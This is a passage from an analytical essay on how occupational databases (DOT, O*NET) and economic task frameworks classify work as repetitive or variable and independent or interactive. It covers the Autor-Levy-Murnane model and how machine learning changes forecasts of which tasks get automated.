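The tasks remain interdependent after the change. The agent still needs the account number before looking up the account. Raveendran and colleagues stress that interdependence between tasks exists regardless of who performs them, and their reasoning doesn't require the performer to be human. Malone and Crowston noted in 1990 that some interactions among computer processes resemble those among people. Social skill matters much less because there is nobody to comfort, although the wording of an answer may still affect what the software does next. Presence no longer matters unless the customer is listening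 in. If the software only passes messages to a person, as when it forwards a nurse's reply to an anxious patient, the nurse is still dealing with the patient and should write with the patient in mind.

A task can therefore stop being interactive because of a decision at another company. A purchasing clerk who haggles over delivery dates with a supplier's sales representative is doing interactive work. If the supplier replaces the representative with an ordering system that offers fixed dates, the clerk just picks a date from a list, which software could probably do too. A forecaster who had correctly scored the task as interactive, and so as hard to automate, would have overestimated how long it would stay that way.

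### A test for any task

To apply these distinctions, choose a task narrow enough to have one purpose and name the other party, if there is one. Then ask four questions:

1. Does the worker have to exchange words with a person? If so, imagine that all the information either side needs had already arrived. If they would have nothing left to say, the interaction only serves the task.
2. If the other person changed course halfway through, would the worker have to change course too? If so, and the other person would then have to respond in turn, the interdependence is reciprocal. If the effect runs only one way, it is sequential.
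3. Would an accurate but tactless worker get noticeably worse results?
4. If the result were identical, would the customer value it less on learning that no person had been involved?

When a bank teller counts out cash, the answer to the first question is yes, but only briefly, because there is nothing left to say once the amount is known. For most customers, the answers to the other questions are no. When the same teller calms someone whose account the bank has frozen, the answers to the first and third questions are clearly yes. The answer to the second depends on whether the teller has to work out a solution with the fraud department or can only pass on its decision. The bank can't answer the fourth by watching the teller, so it would have to ask its customers or offer them both options and see which they choose.

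## How occupational databases and surveys record the two attributes

A bank can ask its own staff and customers those four questions. A forecaster covering every occupation would have to answer them for each of O*NET's 18,838 task statements, about 75,000 answers in all. Most forecasters have instead used ratings that governments had already collected for other purposes, such as matching job seekers to work. These ratings cover both distinctions, but they often measure something slightly different from what the forecaster needs, and nearly all describe whole occupations rather than single tasks.

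### Temperaments in the DOT

Government analysts compiled the DOT largely by visiting workplaces, where they watched people work and interviewed them. From the third edition of 1965 onwards, they also rated the "temperaments" of each occupation. Johnston, in *Connecting Work Temperaments to the Social Security Administration's Mental Residual Functional Capacity*, defines these as the personal traits that workers use to adjust to the requirements of a job. The name is a little misleading, because most of the items describe the work and not the worker. The analysts' handbook of 1991 has eleven temperaments, and four of them cover the two distinctions:

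- performing repetitive duties
- performing a variety of duties
- dealing with people
- working alone or apart in physical isolation from others

The US government was therefore recording both attributes decades before anyone used them to predict what AI would do. The Labor Department did drop the item on working alone for a time because it was of limited use, but restored it in the 1991 handbook along with an item on working under specific instructions.

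Even the restored item measures physical isolation, which differs from independent work as forecasters use the term. A night guard who spends the shift on the radio to a control room is physically isolated but communicates constantly. An accountant in a crowded office may finish a statutory report without discussing it with anyone.

As Johnston points out, the DOT also records only whether a temperament is present, not how much of it the job requires. An analyst rating the loan processor who meets one unusual application in fifty would have to decide whether that amounts to "a variety of duties". Because repetition and variety are separate items, an occupation can have both or neither. That makes some sense for a whole occupation, since a teller's day includes both kinds of work, but it means researchers can't treat the two items as opposite ends of one scale.

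The analysts found temperaments more ambiguous than traits such as physical demands. When reviewers asked how they decided on the ratings, the analysts could say only that they had learned from experience or got a feel for the job. So they relied on the kind of tacit knowledge that Polanyi described to judge whether work was repetitive. According to SkillTRAN, a company that has put the 1991 handbook online, analysts who were unsure of a rating studied the handbook's worked examples. This probably made the ratings more consistent, but two analysts could still disagree about which example a job resembled.

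The DOT has a better measure of variability in its scale of the reasoning an occupation requires, whose six levels Johnston reprints. At level 1, workers follow one- or two-step instructions in standardized situations with few or no variables. They deal with a few variables at level 2, several at level 3, and a variety at level 4, in situations where "only limited standardization exists". Unlike the temperaments, this scale is graded, and it partly describes the cases that workers face. But the levels also rise with intellectual difficulty, and the top two call for logical or scientific thinking, so a physicist who runs the same difficult calculation every week would score high even though the work hardly varies.

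### The DOT's scale of relations to people

For interactive work, the DOT has more than a yes-or-no item. Every occupation has a nine-digit code, and the fifth digit gives the most complex way in which the worker deals with people. The US Department of Labor's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* (1991) defines nine of these functions, with 0 as the most complex:

| Digit | Function | What the worker does |
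|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mentoring | Advises or guides individuals in light of their whole personality |
| 1 | Negotiating | Exchanges ideas with others to reach joint decisions |
| 2 | Instructing | Teaches or trains others, or gives technical recommendations |
| 3 | Supervising | Assigns duties to a group and keeps relations within it harmonious |
| 4 | Diverting | Amuses people, usually on stage, screen or radio |
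| 5 | Persuading | Wins people over to a product, service or opinion |
| 6 | Speaking-signaling | Talks or signals to people to exchange information |
| 7 | Serving | Responds at once to people's needs or wishes |
| 8 | Taking instructions-helping | Carries out a supervisor's orders |

Each function is supposed to include all the simpler ones below it, which is hard to believe because a comedian doesn't normally have to sell anything and a good negotiator may never have supervised anyone. The Labor Department itself calls the order "somewhat arbitrary" and a hierarchy "only in the most general sense", because the functions overlap a great deal.

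The digit is therefore not a reliable measure of how interactive an occupation is, and it is even less reliable as a measure of how hard the occupation would be to automate. Serving ranks near the bottom, but it includes attending to people's unexpressed wishes, which takes more social skill than reading out a train time. Television comedians rank in the middle, although they may have no contact with their audience. The scale also covers animals that workers treat as individuals, so a horse trainer can score as high as a schoolteacher.

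The digit records only the highest function, so it also leaves out how much of the work involves other people. Accountants (160.162-018), bank tellers (211.362-018) and air traffic controllers in a tower (193.162-018) all have a 6 in that position. All three exchange information with people, but the controller does so for most of the shift, while the accountant may send a few emails and then work alone for a week. Jesuthasan and Boudreau use an accountant as their example of independent work, yet the DOT rates accountants and controllers as equally interactive.

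### The workplaces that the analysts visited

The DOT's coverage was also uneven. Cain's *An Assessment of the Dictionary of Occupational Titles* examined the 1977 fourth edition for a National Academies committee. Of 1,950 workplaces that analysts had visited and that had available records, 67 percent were in manufacturing, which accounted for only 8 percent of US workplaces and 32 percent of employment at the time. Retail made up 4 percent of the visits and services 7 percent, though each accounted for 20 percent of employment.

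The occupations in the DOT were lopsided in the same way. About 60 percent of the main titles were in processing, machine trades and benchwork, which employed about 12 percent of workers. Clerical and sales work had 8 percent of the titles and a quarter of the workers. The DOT thus distinguished many kinds of machine operator but grouped large numbers of people who dealt with customers all day under relatively few titles.

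Cain did not call this proof of bias, because the analysts wanted to find every distinct kind of job, not a cross-section of workers. If factory jobs were more diverse, it was right to visit more factories, but nobody had evidence about whether they were. Cain suspected that the analysts were partly following habit, since they drew heavily on the previous edition and many were interested almost exclusively in production jobs.

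A single rating could rest on very little evidence. In a sample of 307 titles, 29 percent rested on just one job analysis, and 11 percent had no documentation except the third edition's definition, which came from analyses done before 1965. A DOT listing of an occupation as repetitive may therefore reflect one analyst's view of one factory on one day. In *Procedures Used to Produce the Fourth Edition DOT*, Cain had to piece together much of the method from staff interviews because the fourth edition's production was "seriously underdocumented".

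### What O*NET asks workers

O*NET replaced the analysts' yes-or-no judgments with questionnaires that go mostly to people who do the work. Its "Work Context" section has separate questions on repetition, freedom, contact and teamwork. These are the four that correspond most closely to the two distinctions, under the names that O*NET used in a 2026 release:

| Item | What it asks | Range of the five answers |
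|---|---|---|
| Importance of Repeating Same Tasks | How important continuous, repetitious activities are to the job | Not important at all to extremely important |
| Determine Tasks, Priorities and Goals | How much freedom the worker has to set them | No freedom to a lot of freedom |
| Contact With Others | How much contact the job requires, in person, by phone or otherwise | No contact to constant contact |
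| Work With or Contribute to a Work Group or Team | How important such interactions are to the job | Not important at all to extremely important |

The question on repetition is about doing the same thing over and over without a break, such as key entry or checking entries in a ledger. This is close to recurrence, the first of the five senses of "repetitive". A surgeon who removes cataracts all week might reasonably give a low answer because each operation is a separate event with a different patient, even though the eyes are much alike. None of the four items measures how similar the cases are, though for machine learning this may matter more than how quickly they follow each other.

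The second item measures discretion. O*NET used to call it "Structured versus Unstructured Work", and economists who include it in a measure of routine work reverse it, so that less freedom counts as more routine. A low score could mean that the work is too simple to leave any choices, or that the employer is strict, as with the teller who has to refuse every request to waive an overdraft fee. The score is a useful guide to how hard the task would be for a machine only when it reflects the simplicity of the work.

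O*NET does better on interactive work, because it separates contact from teamwork. The supermarket cashier would presumably score high on contact and lower on teamwork, while the engineer who designs car doors would score high on teamwork and lower on contact. Other items cover telephone conversations, face-to-face discussions, external customers, conflict situations and angry people, so a forecaster can get some idea of how much social skill an occupation demands. But no item measures whether customers would mind if a machine did the work. Even "Physical Proximity" measures only how close workers stand to other people, so it would be high for anyone in a cramped kitchen.

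O*NET's scores are averages, so they can hide differences between workers in the same occupation. If half the workers have constant contact with others and the other half have none, the mean is 3 out of 5, the same as if everybody had contact about half the time. Forecasters can tell these cases apart by checking the percentage of respondents who gave each answer, which O*NET also publishes.

O*NET's designers evidently think that variability and interaction are related. Their published list links personal qualities to the working conditions that call for them. It links "Adaptability" to twelve conditions, eight of which involve other people, including contact with others, group work, external customers and conflict. It links repeating the same tasks to perseverance, attention to detail and dependability. The list is based on the designers' judgment, not measurements, but if they are right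 that people are a main source of the unexpected at work, scores for the two attributes will tend to correlate. A forecaster who finds that an occupation is both interactive and variable may then be counting the same fact twice.

### Two European classifications

Researchers in Europe have tried to define the concepts clearly before measuring them. Enrique Fernández-Macías, who had studied routine work with Hurley, later developed a taxonomy of tasks with the labor researcher Martina Bisello. It separates the content of work from the methods and tools used to do it. Content can be physical, intellectual or social, and social tasks include serving customers, teaching, selling and managing. Methods cover autonomy, teamwork and routine, and routine includes repetitiveness and standardization. Tools are the machines and computers that people work with.

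This treats repetitiveness as a result of how an employer organizes work, so the same content could be more or less routine in different firms. It also splits interactive work into content, such as a salesperson persuading a customer, and method, such as working in a team. Wageman's example of the manufacturer fits this well, because the product is the same however the workers divide up the job. The distinction matters to forecasters because teamwork and routine may change when a firm reorganizes around a new machine, whereas a therapist will still have to talk to clients.

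However, I think the division is too neat for variability. An emergency nurse's work varies mainly because patients arrive with different problems, and no hospital can change that by reorganizing. The variation belongs to the content of the work at least as much as to its methods.

Mihaylov and Tijdens, whose labels for routine tasks rest on their own judgments of what computers could do, took a different approach. They objected that O*NET offers so many overlapping scales that researchers can pick whichever they like, and that there are nearly as many ways to measure routine work with it as there are papers. The DOT and O*NET also use American occupational categories, so researchers elsewhere have to translate the scores into their own. Mihaylov and Tijdens instead started from the international classification of occupations, which many countries use, and took all 3,264 of the tasks it lists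 for 427 occupations. They assigned each task to one or more of five categories and then calculated the share of each category in each occupation:

- nonroutine analytic
- nonroutine interactive
- routine cognitive
- routine manual
- nonroutine manual

As they expected, managers and professionals had the most analytic and interactive tasks, clerks the most routine cognitive ones, and machine operators and assemblers the most routine manual ones. Their measures also had moderate to strong positive correlations with those of three earlier studies. This suggests the measures are consistent, but it doesn't show that the labels are right, because the earlier studies were designed to measure much the same things.

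The list has no category for routine interactive tasks. A call-center agent who resets a password interacts with a caller and follows a fixed procedure, but a researcher using this scheme has to classify the task as either routine cognitive, which omits the interaction, or nonroutine interactive, which omits the fixed procedure. Researchers therefore can't use the data to find out whether interaction makes repetitive work harder to automate.

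The occupation scores are also sensitive to single labeling decisions. With 3,264 tasks for 427 occupations, an occupation has fewer than eight tasks on average. If an occupation has eight equally weighted tasks and five are routine, its routine share is 62.5 percent. Relabeling one more task as routine raises the share to 75 percent, past the 70 percent mark at which Mihaylov and Tijdens consider an occupation at high risk of automation. They discuss several ways they might have mislabeled tasks. Their high-risk group covers about 11 percent of employment in the Netherlands, but it could be noticeably larger or smaller if someone else labeled the tasks.

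### Ratings of occupations used as ratings of tasks

Mihaylov and Tijdens began with tasks, whereas the DOT's temperaments and O*NET's Work Context items describe occupations. This is the main weakness of the DOT and O*NET measures for judging which tasks a machine could do. Bank tellers, for example, would surely report a great deal of contact with others. If a forecaster applied that score to each of a teller's tasks, balancing the cash drawer after closing would be classified as highly interactive. Similarly, if software developers as a group reported little contact, explaining a design to a colleague could be classified as independent.

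Copying the scores also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. All of a teller's tasks get the same score, so a comparison of 18,838 tasks contains information about only some 900 occupations. Such a study might find that interactive tasks are less exposed to AI when it has shown only that people in less exposed occupations talk more. It couldn't show whether tasks that involve talking are less exposed than other tasks in the same occupation.

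Some researchers guard against this. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), an index of AI exposure, uses language models to score each task after they read about the occupation and, in most cases, six of its O*NET survey results. The prompt describes these results as "occupation-level aggregates" that do not measure the specific task. In the published example, responsibility for other workers' health and safety has a value of 61.2, which the prompt labels "High responsibility". If that is O*NET's usual 0-to-100 scale, it corresponds to an average of about 3.4 on the five-point questionnaire, between the middle answer and the next one up. So the label is stronger than the workers' average answer, and the model still has to judge how much it applies to the specific task.

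An occupational average can also be wrong for a particular employer. In *Work from Home*, Nestoriak and Oh (2026) sorted task descriptions from a US survey of job requirements into O*NET's standard work activities. They found meaningful differences in tasks between jobs in the same occupation, and noted that many other data sources can't capture these differences.

O*NET does collect some ratings for individual tasks. Workers say whether they do a task, how important it is and how often they do it, from yearly or less to hourly or more. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) uses the importance ratings to give an occupation's central tasks more weight than its marginal ones, and found valid ratings for 17,951 of 18,797 tasks. The frequency ratings are more relevant here because they measure how often each task recurs. But frequency alone is a poor guide to the other senses of "repetitive". The payroll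 clerk's task of closing the tax year from a checklist would get the lowest frequency rating, while the nurse's task of sorting emergency patients would get one near the top.

Some task statements could not be classified even with perfect ratings, because a single statement can contain several kinds of work. In the O*NET file of task statements, one task for survey researchers is to "Conduct surveys and collect data" by methods that include interviews, focus groups, literature reviews and file reviews. Running a focus group is highly interactive, while reading old files is highly independent. The file lists 26 respondents for this task and gives occupational experts as the source, but nobody could tell from an average of their answers which kind of work it described.

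### Tasks that the lists leave out

A forecaster also can't label a task that nobody has written down. To build task lists from workers' own accounts, Wang, Haupt and colleagues (2026), in *TaskNet*, interviewed 132 people in six occupations with a software system that turned each account into standard descriptions. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* that the interviews produced 2,726 task descriptions, about 21 per person, which the researchers combined into 202 statements. Analysts at the O*NET Center accepted all 202 as valid, though this doesn't mean that O*NET has added them to its database. Another 318 workers then rated how relevant and important the tasks were.

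Of the 202 statements, 79 had no counterpart in O*NET and 58 refined an existing task. EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O*NET Database* (2026) counts 118 existing O*NET tasks for these occupations, of which TaskNet matched 75 percent. The interviews therefore missed about 30 official tasks, perhaps because those tasks are rare or out of date, or because 22 interviews per occupation were too few.

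A further test suggests that O*NET misses much less of what people do than the roughly two fifths that the 79 new tasks might imply. Wang and colleagues took reports from workers whose interviews they had not used to build the lists, and checked how many of the reported tasks each list covered. TaskNet covered 89 percent and O*NET 79 percent. Many of the new statements must therefore describe things that fewer people mentioned or finer divisions of familiar work.

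TaskNet's lead may also come partly from its longer list, which has 202 statements to O*NET's 118. The test also favored TaskNet because the researchers collected the new reports through the same kind of interview they had used to build its list. In a more neutral comparison, using job advertisements, TaskNet matched 72.5 percent of the listed activities and O*NET matched 70.2 percent. Advertisements have their own bias, because employers mention what they want from applicants and may leave out chores that everyone takes for granted. Still, I put more weight on the finding that specific tasks are missing than on the ten-point gap in coverage.

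The kind of task a list omits matters most for the two attributes. Pfeiffer's assembly workers prevented faults that never appeared in the plant's records, and official lists may well tend to omit improvised repairs and quick conversations with colleagues too. If so, occupations would look more repetitive and more independent in the lists than they are in practice. But the results for AI exposure don't show such a simple pattern. When Wang and colleagues estimated exposure from their own lists instead of O*NET's, the figures rose for some occupations and fell for others.

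According to EconoTimes, a research post by the company Mercor attributes five of the new tasks to the adoption of AI, which either created the task or changed an existing one. Software engineers now design prompts and evaluate AI systems, and legal workers review AI-generated material. Reviewing a generated contract is mostly independent work, and how much it varies depends on the kinds of mistakes the model makes, which may change with the next update.

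## The four combinations of the two attributes

Crossing the two distinctions gives four kinds of task:

| | Independent | Interactive |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive | Entering invoices | Answering billing calls |
| Variable | Proving a theorem | Negotiating a merger |

A clerk who enters invoices copies the supplier's name, the date and the amount into the accounts, then checks the amount against the purchase order. The procedure is the same for every invoice, even though the figures change. The clerk has to contact someone only if a purchase order is missing.

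An agent who answers billing calls follows a procedure that is nearly as fixed: confirm who is calling, open the account, find the charge and explain it. Most callers want to know why their bill went up or when it is due. But the agent has to do this in conversation, sometimes with people who are confused or annoyed. A call can become less repetitive partway through. If the caller has lost a job and can't pay, the agent may have to work out a payment plan, which is closer to a negotiation.

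A mathematician may work alone on a theorem for months, and the method that proved the last one may be useless for this one. Only the method varies, because success always means a valid proof. In a merger negotiation, the criteria for success can also change. Each side's offer depends on what the other has just conceded, and a seller may decide halfway through that keeping the staff matters more than the price.

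Suppose one forecaster thinks variety makes work hard to automate, and another thinks interaction does. Both will expect machines to take over invoices early and merger negotiations late, so the outcomes for those tasks can't show which forecaster is right. But the first will expect billing calls to be easier to automate than theorems, and the second will expect the opposite. A scheme for classifying tasks therefore needs to separate both billing calls and theorems from the other tasks, and the most widely used scheme doesn't do this for billing calls.

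### The missing category

Economists mostly use the same five task categories as Mihaylov and Tijdens. Proving a theorem is nonroutine analytic, negotiating a merger is nonroutine interactive, and processing invoices is routine cognitive, but billing calls and password resets have no category of their own.

The categories go back to the 2003 paper by Autor and colleagues, whose theory covered work that is interactive but repetitive. An opening table lists "repetitive customer service", such as a bank teller's work, among the routine tasks, along with record-keeping and calculation. The paper predicts that computers will substantially replace people in all of them. It also says that computers had already taken over some of the communicating that telephone operators and cashiers used to do. Only "complex" communication was supposed to be out of reach. On this theory, interaction alone doesn't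 protect a worker from being replaced, and billing calls would be a good test of that.

The authors dropped the routine interactive category when they measured tasks in the data. They measured analytic and interactive tasks separately for nonroutine work, but divided routine work only into cognitive and manual. They chose one DOT variable for each category. For nonroutine interactive tasks, they used a rating of whether workers must take responsibility for the direction, control or planning of an activity. For routine cognitive tasks, they used a rating of whether workers must meet set limits, tolerances or standards precisely.

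Neither variable records whether people work with others. Autor and colleagues chose the direction, control and planning variable because it was consistently high in occupations with managerial and interpersonal tasks. Their examples, from the Labor Department's handbook, include a prosecutor in court and the captain of a fishing crew, who deal with people, but also an architect designing houses and an accountant setting up an accounting system, who could do much of this work alone. A billing agent talks all day but directs nobody, so the agent's occupation would probably score low on this variable and seem to involve little interactive work.

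An occupation can score high on both routine cognitive and nonroutine interactive tasks, since its five scores don't have to add up to a fixed total. But researchers can't tell from these two high scores alone whether its workers do tasks in the missing category. The workers might do repetitive tasks with other people, or they might supervise a team in the morning and fill in the same forms alone in the afternoon.

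Later work kept the five categories or merged some of them. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor rebuilt the categories from O*NET ratings in 2011, as Mihaylov and Tijdens describe. Their new interactive measure added up importance ratings for maintaining relationships, guiding subordinates and coaching others. This comes closer to measuring interaction than the DOT variable did, but two of its three items still describe what managers do.

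In *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*, Autor and Price (2013) note that researchers have tended to group nonroutine analytic and interpersonal tasks together as "abstract", which also puts the theorem and the merger in the same category. They list in-person interaction among the demands of nonroutine manual tasks as well. The 2003 paper measured those tasks by eye-hand-foot coordination, which doesn't measure interaction.

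### Variety and dealing with people in one index

Autor and colleagues realized that their choice of variables might look arbitrary, so they repeated the analysis with composite measures. Each composite combined the original variable with three other DOT ratings:

| Category | Original variable | Ratings added in the composite |
|---|---|---|
| Nonroutine interactive | Direction, control and planning | Dealing with people; variety and change; language requirements |
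| Routine cognitive | Set limits, tolerances or standards | Repetitive or continuous work; color discrimination; vocational preparation |

They combined the four ratings by principal components analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures as much of the ratings' shared variation as possible. This is a sensible way to reduce error if all four ratings are imperfect measures of the same thing. However, the composite combines variety and dealing with people, which are different things, into a single number.

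A simpler index might give an occupation one point for variety and one for dealing with people. Merger negotiators would get 2 and invoice clerks 0. Mathematicians would get 1 for variety, and billing agents 1 for dealing with people. If employment grew in the occupations with 2 points and shrank in those with 0, we couldn't tell from the scores whether variety protected the negotiators, dealing with people did, or they needed both. Comparing mathematicians with billing agents would help to settle this, but the index gives them the same score.

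This isn't a serious problem for the 2003 paper's own argument, which is about whether computers moved people from routine to nonroutine work, not which feature of nonroutine work kept computers out. The composites were only a check and gave broadly similar results, although the paper acknowledges that the choice of variables matters. But it would be a mistake to cite findings about "nonroutine interactive" tasks as evidence that dealing with people protects a job, because the variety of those tasks might explain the findings instead.

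### How strongly the attributes are correlated

The best available calculation suggests that repetitive work has a strong tendency to be independent and variable work to be interactive, but with enough exceptions for the missing category to matter. Deming's *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* used O*NET ratings from 1998 and found a correlation of −0.68 between how routine an occupation is and how much social skill it needs. After controlling for ten other task measures, the correlation was still −0.56.

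A correlation of −0.68 means that the two measures share about 46 percent of their variation (0.68 squared). Researchers could still estimate their separate effects in the same analysis, but they would need roughly 1.9 times (1/(1 − 0.46)) as many occupations to match the precision they would get with uncorrelated measures.

The figure only approximates the correlation a forecaster would want, though, which is between repetition and contact with people. Deming measured routineness by averaging two O*NET questions, which ask how important it is to repeat the same activities and how automated the job already is. If machines have so far done less of the work in social occupations, those occupations will look less routine for that reason alone. The social skill measure averages coordination, negotiation, persuasion and awareness of other people's reactions, but doesn't include contact itself.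 Billing agents have constant contact with callers but may not negotiate much, so the correlation between repetition and contact could well be weaker.

Deming also suggests why variable work tends to be interactive. In the paper's model, workers are better at some tasks than at others and can produce more by trading tasks with colleagues. The more a worker's productivity varies from task to task, the more there is to gain from trading, and social skill makes trading easier. A consultant whose projects need law, statistics and good writing gains a lot from colleagues who are better at two of the three, while someone who enters invoices all day has little to trade. If this is right, people often interact because their work is variable. Deming points out that the decline of routine employment can then equally be described as growth in jobs that need social skills.

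Older evidence suggests that the relationship depends on the kind of interaction. In *The Identification, Measurement and Factor Analyses of "Worker-Oriented" Job Variables*, Gordon and McCormick (1963) had six analysts rate 398 jobs from written descriptions, then used factor analysis to find groups of ratings that rise and fall together, called factors. One communication factor consisted of giving directives, instructing and passing on information. Repetitiveness had a loading of −0.51 on this factor, so jobs with a lot of instructing tended not to be repetitive. But repetitiveness did not reach the reporting threshold of 0.30 on the factors for persuading people or for communicating with many kinds of people. It also did not reach the threshold on the factor for contact with the public, which came from a separate analysis of working conditions.

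Persuasion and repetition may still be related, because the communication factors were correlated with each other, at between 0.43 and 0.63, so jobs with little instructing also tended to have little persuading. The sample also contained very few jobs like the billing agent's. Gordon and McCormick chose jobs in proportion to the number of titles in the DOT, which listed many factory jobs, so only 20 of the 400 were in clerical and sales occupations and 12 in services. The result still makes sense, because people who instruct others usually have some authority over how the work is done, while a ticket clerk can deal with the public all day without any.

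All these correlations are between features of whole jobs or occupations, and they could be quite different for single tasks. A manager might write a new strategy alone every quarter and read out the same safety briefing to staff every morning. Writing the strategy is variable and independent, while reading out the briefing is repetitive and interactive. A survey could rate the whole job as both variable and interactive, although neither task is both.

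### Schemes that keep the attributes apart

*Offshoring and the Onshore Composition of Tasks and Skills* (Becker, Ekholm and Muendler, 2012) classifies tasks by the tools people use. A German survey had asked workers which of 81 tools they used, from hand tools to computers. For each tool, the researchers decided separately whether using it implied nonroutine work and whether it implied interactive work. As a guide, they treated work as routine if a young apprentice could do it unaided in the first week. They coded a cash register as routine and interactive, so the scheme has a category that fits a supermarket cashier's work.

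A billing agent's work doesn't count as interactive in Becker and colleagues' data, because they counted only face-to-face interaction. They wanted to know which work firms could move abroad, and an agent who works by telephone doesn't need to be near the caller. Their definition was reasonable for that purpose, but a forecaster who used the data to study automation would wrongly classify call center work as independent.

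The study also shows that a few coding decisions can change a correlation substantially. Across plants owned by German multinationals, the correlation between the shares of pay going to nonroutine and interactive work was 0.47 under a strict coding and 0.77 under a more lenient one. The lenient coding treated basic office software as a sign of nonroutine work and counted some doubtful cases, such as surveillance cameras and cargo cranes, as interactive. The two attributes share about a fifth of their variation under the strict coding and about three fifths under the lenient one.

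The management scholar Thomas Davenport drew up a matrix for knowledge work, which Distance Consulting describes. One axis runs from individuals to collaborative groups, and the other from routine work to work that needs interpretation and judgment. The examples are from Davenport's own account in McKinsey Quarterly's *Rethinking knowledge work*:

| | Routine | Interpretation and judgment |
|---|---|---|
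| Individuals | Transaction: claims processing, call centers | Expert: physicians ordering treatment |
| Collaborative groups | Integration: lower-level software development | Collaboration: investment bankers crafting big deals |

Davenport used the matrix to choose tools for workers, not to predict which workers machines would replace. Systems that send each worker the next case and everything needed to handle it suited transaction work, while bankers working on a deal needed free access to information.

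Davenport puts call centers in the cell for routine work done by individuals, rather than the one for routine work done with other people, because the axis measures how much workers depend on one another and doesn't count contact with customers. Billing calls are therefore grouped with claims processing, which closely resembles entering invoices. To study whether customers' feelings make work harder to automate, a researcher using the matrix would need to add a separate measure of customer contact.

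Margaryan, Milligan and Littlejohn (2011), in *Validation of Davenport's classification structure of knowledge‐intensive processes*, tested Davenport's matrix with a survey of 459 knowledge workers at a multinational company. The vast majority didn't fit into any one of the four types. The researchers found four groupings in the answers, but only the expert type matched one of Davenport's, and the four groupings didn't form a matrix.

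This is a stronger objection to sorting people into cells than to sorting tasks, because most jobs contain several kinds of task. Margaryan and colleagues called one of their groupings "low-agency collaboration", and it combined features of Davenport's collaboration and transaction types. These workers apparently collaborated with others but had little control over how they did it, which is close to the repetitive interactive work that the economists' categories leave out.

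## Why repetitive work was expected to be automated first, and what machine learning changed

Forecasters have traditionally expected machines to take over repetitive work before variable work because of how people used to program computers. The argument has three premises:

1. A computer can do a task only if someone gives it explicit rules.
2. People can state the rules of repetitive tasks.
3. People can't state the rules of variable tasks.

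If all three are true, computers can do only repetitive tasks, so employers will automate those first.

Autor and colleagues illustrate the need for rules with the Jacquard loom of 1801, which they call arguably the first digital computer. Punched cards controlled the pattern it wove, and one surviving program uses more than 10,000 cards to weave a portrait of Jacquard in black and white silk. The loom could weave such an intricate picture only because someone had specified each step in advance. They argue that the computers of 2003, though enormously faster, depended on stored instructions in the same way.

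The other two premises were only roughly true even then, as reading scrawled checks and calculating income tax show. But repetition and explicit rules occurred together often enough in bookkeeping, telephone exchanges and assembly lines for the argument to work well there.

### A model of cheaper computing

Even if a computer can do a task, an employer may find people cheaper. Autor and colleagues therefore built an economic model of what happens as the price of computing falls. In the model, the economy's output is

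Q = (L_R + C)^(1−b) × L_N^b

L_R is routine labor, L_N is nonroutine labor, and C is computer capital, measured by how much routine work it can do. The number b lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when production relies more on nonroutine work. Routine labor and computers are added together because firms can replace one with the other, unit for unit. Nonroutine labor multiplies that sum, so firms need some of it however many computers they buy.

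No firm will pay more for routine labor than for computing that does the same work, so the routine wage equals the price of computing, p. Let r be the ratio of routine to nonroutine input, (L_R + C) / L_N. An extra unit of routine input adds (1 − b) × r^(−b) to output, and firms keep adding units until this equals p. An extra unit of nonroutine labor adds b × r^(1−b) to output, which is the nonroutine wage.

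With b = 0.5, the ratio r works out as (0.5/p)². Suppose the price of computing starts at 0.5 and then halves:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Price of computing | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Ratio of routine to nonroutine input | 1 | 4 |
| Routine wage | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Nonroutine wage | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Halving the price of computing quadruples the ratio of routine to nonroutine input and doubles the nonroutine wage. Computers supply all of the extra routine input, while some people leave routine work. At the old wages, a worker who can supply either 10 units of routine work or 4 units of nonroutine work would earn 5 from routine work or 2 from nonroutine work. At the new wages, the same worker would earn 2.5 from routine work or 4 from nonroutine work, and so switches but still earns less than before. Even if a forecaster is right that nonroutine work will grow and pay better, some of the people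 who move into it may earn less than they did in routine work.

### Changes in American work from 1970 to 1998

Autor and colleagues tested the model on US data. They used DOT ratings to rank occupations from 0 to 100 on each kind of task, in steps they call centiles, relative to the work people did in 1960. The average worker therefore stood at 50 on every scale in 1960, and later averages show whether people had moved into occupations with more or less of that kind of work. Between 1970 and 1998, the averages changed as follows:

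| Kind of task | Change in centiles |
|---|---|
| Nonroutine interactive | +11.5 |
| Nonroutine analytic | +6.8 |
| Routine manual | −4.3 |
| Routine cognitive | −8.7 |

The timing mostly fits the model. Routine cognitive and routine manual work both grew during the 1960s. Routine cognitive work began to decline in the 1970s, while routine manual work leveled off in the 1970s and declined in the 1980s. However, nonroutine analytic and interactive work was already growing in the 1960s, before most firms had computers. Its growth sped up afterwards, but computers can't explain all of it.

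The researchers also found that industries with more routine work tended to adopt computers faster. Across 140 industries, those with a routine share 10 percentage points higher in 1960 ranked, on average, about 19 points higher in computer use in 1997. That is a large difference, but the routine share explained only 10 percent of the variation between industries, so it did not reliably predict computer use in any one industry.

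These results are good evidence about rule-following software but weaker evidence about repetition as such. The score for routine manual work, for example, is a rating of finger dexterity, on which a surgeon would presumably rank high. The model also takes as given which tasks computers can do, so it predicts how firms and workers respond when computers get cheaper, not which tasks computers will be able to do next.

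### The premise that machine learning removed

Autor and colleagues considered neural networks, which learn patterns from examples. They wrote in a footnote that such programs had so far played little part in the computer revolution, and that speech recognition could handle words and short phrases but only rudimentary conversation.

Machine learning makes the first premise false. The other two may still be true, since nobody has written down the rules for reading a scrawled 7, but they no longer determine what a computer can do. If AI can do nonroutine work, it belongs next to L_N in the equation, as computers are next to L_R. Its price would then limit the nonroutine wage, and cheaper computing might not raise that wage.

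Even though the original argument has lost a premise, repetitive work could still be automated first, for at least three reasons: repetition supplies training examples, makes results easier to check, and spreads the cost of setup over many repetitions.

An accounts department that has processed 50,000 invoices has 50,000 examples of an invoice and its correct entry. But the examples don't have to come from one office or worker. A small-town lawyer may draft a franchise agreement once in a career, while an AI model may have trained on thousands that other lawyers drafted. The task is variable for this lawyer but repetitive for the profession, and a survey of how often workers repeat tasks would miss that.

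Repetition also allows an employer to check a sample instead of every case. If a manager picks 200 of the 50,000 invoices at random and finds no errors, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1.5 percent of all the entries are wrong. Sampling doesn't work for merger negotiations, because an employer can learn little from one about how well the next will go.

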